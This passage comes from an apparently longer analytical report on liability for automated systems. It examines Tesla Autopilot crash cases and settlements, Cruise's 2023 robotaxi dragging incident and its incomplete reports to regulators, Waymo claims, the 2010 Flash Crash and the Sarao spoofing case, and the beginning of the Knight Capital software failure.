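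Criminal courts cannot divide fault this way. In December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were inside. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter in what was probably the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, although the victims' families sued it.

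A Tesla engineer testified in Riad's case that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, and that the data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. The Florida plaintiffs alleged a very similar flaw, since a hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver is looking at the road. This evidence might have shifted some of the fault to Tesla in a civil trial, but in a manslaughter case it could at most have made Riad's conduct look less grossly careless. No jury considered it because he entered a plea. His sentence resembles the one Rafaela Vasquez received for the crash in Tempe, and neither conviction took the company's part in the accident into account.

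### Why Tesla refused one settlement and agreed to others

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Florida case for $60 million before the trial. The refusal may have been reasonable at the time, though it looks disastrous now. Tesla had won the earlier trials, and even if its lawyers had foreseen that a loss would cost $243 million, refusing made financial sense as long as they put the chance of losing below 25 per cent. The final cost depends on the appeal. The table leaves out interest and lawyers' fees.

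| If the Eleventh Circuit ... | Tesla pays | Compared with settling for $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| upholds the whole judgment | $242.57 million | $182.57 million more |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million | $110.28 million more |
| limits punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.14 million | $25.14 million more |
| removes punitive damages | $42.57 million | $17.43 million less |
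| rules that Tesla is not liable | Nothing | $60 million less |

Tesla has also asked to have the total compensation reduced from $129 million to no more than $69 million. With that reduction, and punitive damages equal to its share of the compensation, Tesla would pay about $45.5 million and be better off.

The verdict matters to Tesla mainly because of the lawsuits that may follow. Even $243 million is less than a day's revenue for Tesla, and Fintool, an investors' site, quotes a securities filing in which the company calls the sum it has set aside for the case immaterial. But Electrek puts the claims Tesla faces over its driving software at up to $14.5 billion. That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because plaintiffs ask for more than they get. In Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, injury lawyers predicted that the verdict would encourage other victims to go to trial.

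Tesla was settling such cases well before 2025. It reached a confidential agreement just before trial with the family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died when his car hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled more of its pending cases in 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). One of them, settled in June, was over the death of a pedestrian and involved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance product.

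The most recent of these settlements, in September 2026, ended a case that would have tested Tesla's advertising more directly than the Florida one. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, travelling on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway. His brother was badly hurt. Their family alleged that he had trusted the car because of what Tesla and Musk had said about it. The misrepresentation claim in Florida failed because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said, but Mendoza Martinez was the customer, so his family's claim did not have that weakness. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". That ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, and because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the claim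 was true.

#### What stays secret

A confidential settlement usually hides the amount and often leaves internal documents under any secrecy order the court made while the parties were exchanging evidence. The next victim's lawyer has to request the same records without knowing which ones exist. In the Florida case, it took an outside researcher to find some of the records.

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows how uneven access to the data can be. A Tesla hit a house at over 70 mph and killed Martha Avila, who was standing in her front room. Within days, Tesla's head of AI said online that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden the software. In ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026), the family's lawyer said that Tesla clearly had the data and he did not. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal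 Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators agreed with Tesla about the accelerator. Tesla's records will sometimes clear it, but the company can choose when to publish them and when to settle without doing so.

Confidential settlements keep less information from regulators than from later victims. NHTSA can demand documents regardless of any private contract, and since 2021 it has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. But it has to know what to ask for, and lawsuits are one way of finding out. A lawyer for the parents of a young woman who had died in a General Motors car discovered that the company had quietly changed a faulty ignition switch. GM settled confidentially with the parents in 2013 and began recalling cars with the old switch only the following year. A Florida statute makes agreements to conceal a public hazard unenforceable, but most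 states have no such general rule.

#### Reasons for settling

A company may have good reasons to settle even if it has nothing to hide. A trial takes months of executives' and engineers' time and can expose software and internal emails to competitors. Juries are hard to predict, especially on punitive damages, and a company may sensibly pay $20 million to avoid a small chance of losing $300 million even if it thinks it did nothing wrong. A loss can also hurt the company in later cases, because some courts let new plaintiffs rely on an earlier jury's finding that a product was defective. Carscoops's assumption that Tesla wanted to avoid a huge award and a public examination of Musk's statements in the Mendoza case is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

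Victims also have good reasons to settle. Benavides's estate sued in 2021, and more than seven years after her death, her parents are still waiting for an appeal court to decide what Tesla owes them. A settlement would have paid them sooner and spared them a trial about how she died. It would probably have kept most of the evidence about McGee's strikeouts and the missing crash data out of public view.

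## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: penalties for an incomplete report

In the Florida case, a jury compared what a driver and a manufacturer had each done wrong, but a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver started an accident and fled, and an empty robotaxi run by Cruise made it worse. Three authorities later fined Cruise for how it had described the accident. General Motors (GM) had bought most of Cruise in 2016, in a deal that valued the three-year-old company at $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

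### Two separate harms

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman walked into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, then threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her.

Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on these events, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting the woman, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds before impact. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.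 People typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and would have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop.

This does not entirely clear the software. It tracked both the Nissan and the woman, but did not account for the possibility that they might collide, or for where she might end up if they did. Between the Nissan's impact and the start of braking, the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Exponent thought that some human drivers would have braked when they saw the first collision, but it did not calculate how much less severe the second would have been if the car had braked earlier.

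The dragging is a separate matter, because an alert human driver would have felt the impact and stayed put to find out what had happened. The car instead decided to pull over, in these steps:

1. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could see only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software lost track of where she was.
2. The collision-detection system registered a hit, looked up her last recorded position and concluded that she had struck the side of the car and not the front.
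3. The software treated a side collision as less serious. It chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane when it came to a halt. But its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.
5. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the car moved off with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph.
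6. It stopped about 20 feet further on, because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others and the software took this for a fault in the car.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not track them, so detecting them did not cause the car to stop. Without the wheel fault, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

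Cruise's engineers had designed the software to treat anything that was not a vehicle as a person after a collision, so it made no difference that the car had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian. But they had not prepared for the car getting her location wrong. In a lawsuit, that gap would have been a promising basis for a design claim against Cruise, though doctors might have struggled to say which injuries came from the dragging and which from the two impacts.

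### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted that the car seemed to have moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had heard about this before the company met any regulator. According to notes of a preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident, say nothing about the dragging and wait for questions.

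| Authority | What it learned on 3 October | When it learned the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | On a morning video call, the picture failed before the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon. It left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 10 October and described it in a third on 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Cruise says it played the full video, with glitches; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Another agency told the DMV, which received the full video on 13 October |
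| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | A Cruise employee described the accident by phone without the pull-over | Cruise sent the video on 19 October, with written answers that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials | The video played properly, and they asked why the car had moved with a woman under it | At the same meeting |

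The video failed because the employee playing it had a poor internet connection at home. On the NHTSA call, he said that moving the car with a pedestrian underneath was the last thing anyone would want to do. He was probably talking about the rescue, but none of his colleagues added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath.

Two facts are disputed. A forensic search of the employee's computer could not establish which video the DMV saw. In a sworn statement filed by CPUC (2023), an analyst said that the employee who phoned her did not offer any video. He says he did, and internal messages written before the dispute support him.

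Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and a bad connection cannot explain that omission. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting required companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required two people, including the deputy general counsel, to approve the first report. For the second, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the accident or the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging in the third report only after GM pressed for it.

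Cruise gave journalists the least accurate account, telling them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. It continued to say so for hours after its senior managers knew this was false.

#### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive a regulator. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send NHTSA the video the same day. But the firm did not interview any of the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the Uber case, notes that the firm was working for GM as well as Cruise. The report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but, as Smith (2024) points out, contains nothing about GM's.

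Cruise took two positions that are hard to reconcile. When it settled with NHTSA in September 2024, it maintained that it had reviewed the matter reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Less than two months later, it accepted responsibility for a federal crime that requires intent. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the charge as providing a false record to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. But a company that can end a criminal case for $500,000 has good reason to admit things it might have contested at trial, so the admission is weaker evidence of intent than it appears.

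Luu, an engineer who summarized the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies and more open than at most of them. That may well be true, but it strengthens the case for penalties. If software companies are used to answering only the questions they are asked, a regulator of dangerous machines has to teach them to volunteer relevant information.

### What each consequence cost

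GM reported an adjusted operating loss of about $2.7 billion at Cruise for 2023. Cruise earned very little, so its spending was close to that amount, or about $7.4 million a day.

| Consequence | What it was for | Amount | Time Cruise took to spend as much in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 | The driving and the reporting | No sum, no end date | |
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | The driving | The cost of new software | |
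| Departures, by January 2024 | Mostly the reporting and the lost business | 11 people connected with the briefings, and a 24 per cent cut in staff | |
| Settlement with the woman | Her injuries | $8 million, reported | 26 hours |
| CPUC penalty, June 2024 | The reporting | $112,500 | 22 minutes |
| NHTSA civil penalty, September 2024 | The reporting | $1.5 million | 5 hours |
| Criminal fine and three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | The reporting | $500,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
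| GM's closure of the robotaxi business, December 2024 | A business decision | More than $10 billion invested since 2016 | Nearly 4 years |

The settlement figure comes from SFist (2024); other press reports gave a range of $8 million to $12 million. Even at $8 million, the woman received almost four times the three authorities' combined fines of $2.1 million, which equaled less than seven hours of Cruise's spending.

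The CPUC's penalty is the clearest example of Cruise being fined for its reporting rather than for the crash. Claims Journal (2024) explains that the commission multiplied a daily maximum of $7,500 by the 15 days for which Cruise had withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the CPUC asked why it should not pay the full $112,500. The severity of the woman's injuries did not enter into the calculation. NHTSA's penalty was for incomplete reports, and the criminal charge was for a false one. Cruise did not describe the dragging to NHTSA until its third report, which did so in one sentence of 18 words. If Cruise had given that sentence to each agency on 3 October, it would probably have owed none of these fines, even though the car's driving would have been the same.

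NHTSA had little basis for fining Cruise for how the car drove, because no federal standard specified how well an automated system had to drive. It could investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall, in which the company fixes the fault at its own expense. Cruise recalled its software voluntarily and said the new version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. The recall, unlike the fines, addressed the danger, but it did not punish anyone for creating it.

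The main sanction for the driving came from the state. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds for stopping Cruise's commercial service. The first was that the cars were not safe for public use, because they might further injure a pedestrian who was already hurt. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information at the meeting on 3 October.

### Fines or the loss of permission to operate

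The case for the fines is that regulators seldom witness a crash and have to rely on the company's account of it. NHTSA noticed the omission only because it could compare Cruise's account with the video. If companies could leave out the worst part of an accident without penalty, regulators would miss dangerous faults, and *p*, the chance that a company pays for the harm it does, would fall for every kind of accident. Britain took a similar view in 2024 and made it a criminal offence to withhold safety information about a self-driving vehicle.

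Besides the $500,000 payment, the criminal agreement required a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors, who could revive the charge if Cruise broke its promises. Motor Authority reports that NHTSA's order required quarterly meetings for at least two years. The omission probably did limited harm, because NHTSA had the full video within hours.

Fines also leave the cars on the road. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers, grounding a fleet over one fault may cause more injuries than it prevents. The DMV's power to suspend is also blunt. It stopped Cruise's driverless service immediately, partly because of a disputed meeting, and requesting a hearing would not have delayed the order. Many of the employees who lost their jobs had nothing to do with the briefings.

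The fines were tiny compared with what Cruise stood to gain. The day after the crash, it was due to meet the DMV's director to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. A company would have had little financial reason to volunteer bad news if it expected a fine equal to seven hours of its spending when caught, and expected its expansion to stay on course otherwise. There is no evidence that anyone at Cruise made this calculation, but the fines would not have discouraged anyone from making it.

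The suspension was a sanction in Cooter's sense because it prohibited the conduct instead of charging for it. It came 22 days after the crash, and the first fine came eight months later. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and made any return depend on satisfying the department, so Cruise could not end the suspension by paying. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that within days the company had grounded its driverless cars everywhere, including in states that had not suspended it. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. According to NBC Bay Area, Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended when it paid the CPUC's penalty the following June.

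Cruise kept spending while it had no driverless service to sell. GM put in another $850 million in 2024, about 400 times the three fines combined. EVMagz links that funding to a resumption of testing. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

It is less certain that the suspension caused Cruise to fail. When GM stopped funding robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition. Cruise had been losing around $2 billion a year before the crash, and Argo AI, a rival backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had closed in 2022 without any comparable scandal. But Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, while Cruise was still shut out. The suspension therefore worsened the competition that GM cited.

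It is also unclear how much of the suspension was a punishment for poor disclosure. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. The October accident was much more serious, and the department might have suspended the permits anyway. But Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, and if that is right, losing the permits was the main penalty for Cruise's silence. Other companies that need a licence can learn more from that than from the fines. A carmaker selling driver assistance to the public needs no such permit for each service, so the threat of suspension would work less well against it.

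### Claims against robotaxi companies since Cruise

Waymo has become the main defendant, partly because it drives much further than its rivals. Its early record on injury claims was good. In a study published in December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, and the count does not include how much was paid to settle the claims.

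Some newer claims concern what happens around the car rather than how it steers. In June 2025 a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo in San Francisco. She alleged that a passenger had opened the door of a stopped Waymo into her path, that the car's warning system had failed to alert the passenger, and that the impact threw her into a second Waymo blocking the bike lane. A human taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait. Because the car had no driver, a court has to decide how to divide that job between the company and the passenger.

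Regulators have mostly responded to Waymo's driving by opening investigations, and Waymo has mostly responded by issuing recalls. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after minor collisions with gates and chains. That autumn, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses while children were getting on or off. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at those times, but Waymo refused. The district also recorded further violations after the company said it had made changes. Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked car and that its vehicle braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact.

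Regulators have both tightened and loosened reporting rules. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) set new requirements for reporting incidents and collisions in the same month that Cruise admitted the criminal charge. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed its order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. California has also begun to let police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

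In many recent crashes, a human driver hit the robotaxi. One in Los Angeles in July 2026 began much like the Cruise accident. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car struck a woman pushing a cart across the street, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo did not run over the pedestrian. Waymo's report to NHTSA, summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, covered the first collision and the pedestrian's injuries as well as the injuries that two Waymo riders said they had suffered. The riders' obvious claim is against the driver who swerved, but if that driver has little insurance, their lawyers will have a reason to look for something Waymo's car could have done better.

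## The Flash Crash of 2010: a market-wide failure and one convicted trader

In each of the road accidents, investigators could identify the machines that had done the harm. That is much harder in a financial market, where thousands of programs react to one another's orders. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Regulators first traced the crash to a mutual fund's lawful sell order. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, with contributing to it.

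In algorithmic trading, programs decide when to send an order, at what price and of what size. Some only feed a large order into the market in small pieces. High-frequency trading firms use much faster programs, which buy and sell all day, hold what they buy very briefly and aim for a tiny profit on each trade. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) attributed 50 to 70 per cent of American share trading to these firms. People write the instructions in advance, because nobody could approve trades that take millionths of a second.

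### Thirty-six minutes

That September, two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account of the day, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. Shares were already falling, partly over worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so an investor who owns shares can sell it as protection against a fall. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

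This rule treats volume as a sign of how much selling the market can absorb, but on 6 May volume was misleading. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new long-term buyers had arrived. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas the fund had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many.

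Kirilenko and colleagues' figures, together with those of the regulators, show how small the capacity of short-term traders was beside the fund's order.

| | E-mini contracts |
|---|---|
| The fund's whole order | 75,000 |
| Sold by 2:45 p.m. | About 35,000 |
| Long-term investors' sales in excess of long-term purchases, in the minutes before the crash | About 30,000 |
| Most that the high-frequency traders held at once | About 4,000 |
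| Most that slower short-term traders held at once | 1,500 |
| Buy orders left at 2:45:28 p.m. | Fewer than 1,050 |

The study used a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account behind each one. From more than 15,000 accounts, Kirilenko and colleagues picked out those that traded regularly but kept their holdings close to zero, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They then compared changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before. So the fast traders did not suddenly turn on the market. They behaved as usual, and their usual practice was to hold very little for a very short time. (The study is not fully independent of the official account, since the regulators relied partly on an early version of it.)

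At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trades could have moved the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause. Trading then resumed with an auction, and the price soon began to rise.

Individual shares kept falling. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a retrospective by the securities industry trade body SIFMA, the fall had caused systems to pause at firms that normally stand ready to trade. Some sell orders then met placeholder bids of a cent that dealers had posted only because they had to quote some price. The SEC's chair told Congress that Procter & Gamble had dropped about 37 per cent, and that one share had gone from over $40 to a penny. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at one point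 and closed 3.2 per cent lower.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, so an investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the 2:40 price was left with the loss.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the focus on the fund. It described the order as legitimate hedging that made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. The second figure is a weak defence, because the program's rule kept its share near 9 per cent however fast it sold. But CME was right that the sale was lawful, and no regulator accused Waddell & Reed of breaking a rule.

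### The case against Navinder Sarao

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as it moved, so that nobody was likely to accept them. Other traders' programs treated these orders as heavy selling and lowered their prices. Sarao could sell before the price fell and buy back more cheaply afterwards.

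The *Sarao Criminal Complaint* alleged that Sarao had done this many times between April 2010 and April 2014, including on the day of the crash. British police arrested him in April 2015, and the CFTC (2015) brought a parallel civil case for manipulation and spoofing. He faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, which made him the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in American futures markets, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016).

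In the civil case, Sarao agreed to a permanent trading ban. He also agreed to pay a penalty of $25,743,174.52 and surrender $12,871,587.26 in profits, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. The penalty was twice the profits, so he owed three times what he had gained. Those terms would deter a trader who weighed only the money if he thought his chance of getting caught was above one in three. In 2010, when nobody had yet gone to prison for spoofing, few traders would have put it that high.

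By his sentencing in January 2020, Sarao had spent four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that the judge added a year of home detention but no further prison time, citing his "extraordinary cooperation". He had shown investigators videos of his trading and taught them how to spot cheats in the record of orders. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that the government reprogrammed its detection software with his help and afterwards charged more than a dozen people, some from the high-frequency firms he detested.

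### Whether he caused the crash

None of this required proof that Sarao had caused the crash. Spoofing is a crime because of what the trader intends when he places the order, whatever happens to the market. His spoofing count could not have covered 6 May, because Congress did not outlaw spoofing by name until that July. The fraud charge did not depend on that law, and in the civil settlement he admitted running his program on 6 May, according to Mondaq. But he never faced a trial, so no court decided whether prices would have collapsed without him.

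The best evidence against him is the size of his orders. Prosecutors alleged that they made up about 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market on 6 May, when buyers were already scarce. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, some five minutes before the price hit bottom, and he spoofed for years without another crash on this scale. The absence of other crashes doesn't prove much, because Waddell & Reed had also made a similar sale before without causing one. His spoofing and the Waddell & Reed sale may each have been harmless on most days but dangerous together.

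Economists have studied the day with different data, and most of it says little about Sarao:

- Kirilenko and colleagues saw only completed trades. Orders that a trader cancelled are missing from their data, so they could not measure spoofing at all.
- David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara used a measure of how one-sided trading was and found abnormal levels hours before the crash. Sarao's program ran for part of that time, but the measure cannot separate his influence from general nervousness.
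- Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund's own trades. They argue that the link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Traders normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the dearer one, and when they stop, a seller has fewer buyers to draw on.
- Nanex, a market data firm, blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the New York exchange's data feed, along with bad news from Greece and E-mini selling. It also argued that the fund's program had only waited for buyers and never sold at whatever price they offered. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders did exactly that.

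The most direct study of Sarao's role is a 2016 paper by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, which Yadav cites. They examined records of orders as well as trades, and built a simulation in which a large sale in a nervous market could cause a crash without any spoofing. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. A simulation can show only that the crash could have happened without him, but prosecutors never published a comparable analysis supporting the opposite conclusion. The sell order probably mattered much more than Sarao did, though he was still guilty of spoofing.

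### Three standards that fit badly

Yadav argues that all three of the law's usual tests for liability (intent, negligence and strict liability) work poorly when programs do the trading.

A test of intent suits a case like Sarao's, because the purpose of his program was to show false orders. But a program with a lawful aim can also disrupt a market. Sending and cancelling masses of orders may be the most efficient way to find the best price or keep a place in the queue. In one of Yadav's examples, the broker Citadel Securities sent 65,000 orders for shares in a casino company in under a minute and cancelled every one. Citadel said that its floods of orders were errors, and regulators accepted this. Other traders' programs receive the same data whatever the reason for a cancellation. Yadav therefore expects authorities to punish familiar tricks and leave newer forms of disruption unpunished.

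Most of the firms involved on 6 May could have defended themselves against a negligence claim. High-frequency traders limited their losses, and dealers stopped trading when prices made no sense. Yadav mainly argues that some errors are unavoidable because people have to write trading programs for future markets they cannot predict. Small errors spread because exchanges are linked and many programs react alike. She cites a count of 18,520 miniature crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, each lasting about a second and a half. Firms have less reason to prevent such errors if the law tolerates them, but punishing even small ones would create more offenders than regulators can pursue, and firms may take extra risks to recover what they spent on precautions.

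This assessment of the sell program is rather lenient. A price limit is an ordinary setting, and a court could have found it careless to omit one without expecting anyone to foresee the crash. Investors would have found it harder to recover damages than to prove carelessness, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses.

Yadav's first objection to strict liability is that a trading firm cannot forecast its errors, whereas a toymaker can estimate that 5 per cent of its toys will be defective and set money aside. This objection is not very convincing, since unpredictable danger is one of the traditional reasons for strict liability, and a firm that cannot estimate its risks can trade less or use simpler programs. Her second objection, a version of the deterrence trap, is stronger. A firm that expects even a modest mistake to ruin it may as well "go for broke" with a riskier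 strategy.

It is also unclear what the firm should pay for. News reports put the fall in share values at about $1 trillion, but prices recovered most of that within half an hour, and buyers at the bottom gained what sellers lost. The lasting harm was a small fraction of the $1 trillion, and making a firm pay the full amount would give it far too much reason to stay out of the market.

Dividing the blame among firms is no easier. A program that keeps trading on a false price helps spread it, but one that stops removes a buyer when buyers are scarcest. Regulators would have to say which a careful trader should have chosen.

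Investigators can't always identify a culprit, even with complete records. When the price of American government bonds swung sharply up and down within minutes in October 2014, an official investigation found several contributing factors but no single cause.

Yadav would make exchanges strictly liable for losses that a disruptive trader cannot pay, with a shared fund behind them. Exchanges see orders first and can halt trading, but they also earn fees from their busiest customers, which discourages them from being strict. The Chicago exchange had questioned Sarao about his orders by the spring of 2010, and he went on spoofing for years. Yadav accepts that exchanges would pass some of the cost on in higher fees. (Other rules put duties on the trading firms themselves, which must keep checks on their own software.)

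### Circuit breakers

If assigning blame works so poorly in these markets, regulators might do better to focus on stopping a crash as it happens. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The five-second pause in Chicago was one, and it worked without anyone proving intent, carelessness or causation. The criminal case against Sarao began almost five years after the crash and took nearly five more to finish.

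There were also gaps in the market's circuit breakers that day. A market-wide halt in American share trading would have been triggered by a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, but the index lost about 9 per cent at its worst. Individual shares had no coordinated pauses, and they kept falling after the futures market had steadied. Within weeks the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares, which it later replaced with moving price bands outside which shares cannot trade. It also lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7 per cent. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, falls of 7 per cent halted all American share trading for 15 minutes on four days.

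Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the new rules triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares inside them were not trading. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. Yadav also favours slowing trading at risky moments, such as the release of important economic figures, so that programs and exchanges have time to check bad information before it spreads. She concedes that this would make some accidents smaller but would not prevent them.

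Circuit breakers are a good response to a cascade that nobody intended, and clearly better than prosecution, but they do not stop ordinary spoofing. Sarao made his money from price movements far too small to trigger a halt, and stopping him required someone to find out who had sent the orders and why. A halt also returns no money to people who sold before it began. Under Yadav's scheme, the investor who sold at 59 per cent below could at least have brought a claim against the exchanges' fund without proving which of several thousand programs had caused the loss.

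## Knight Capital and Citigroup: fines for weak controls over trading software

On 1 August 2012, a trading program belonging to Knight Capital disrupted the market and in 45 minutes made trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, imposed a $12 million penalty because Knight lacked the checks that would have stopped the program. Regulators can punish a missing or weak check of this kind, known as a control failure, without finding that any individual meant harm or was careless. British regulators took the same approach after a mistake by a Citigroup trader in 2022.

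### Forty-five minutes at Knight

The program was an order router, which took a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until the parent was filled. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a count of the shares already traded to stop the router at the right point. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The function would now keep sending child orders after the parent was filled, but this did no harm as long as it stayed off.

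In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight marked the qualifying orders with a reused flag, a yes-or-no setting that had previously switched on old code called Power Peg. It meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would trigger only the new code. But a technician installing the new code in late July missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

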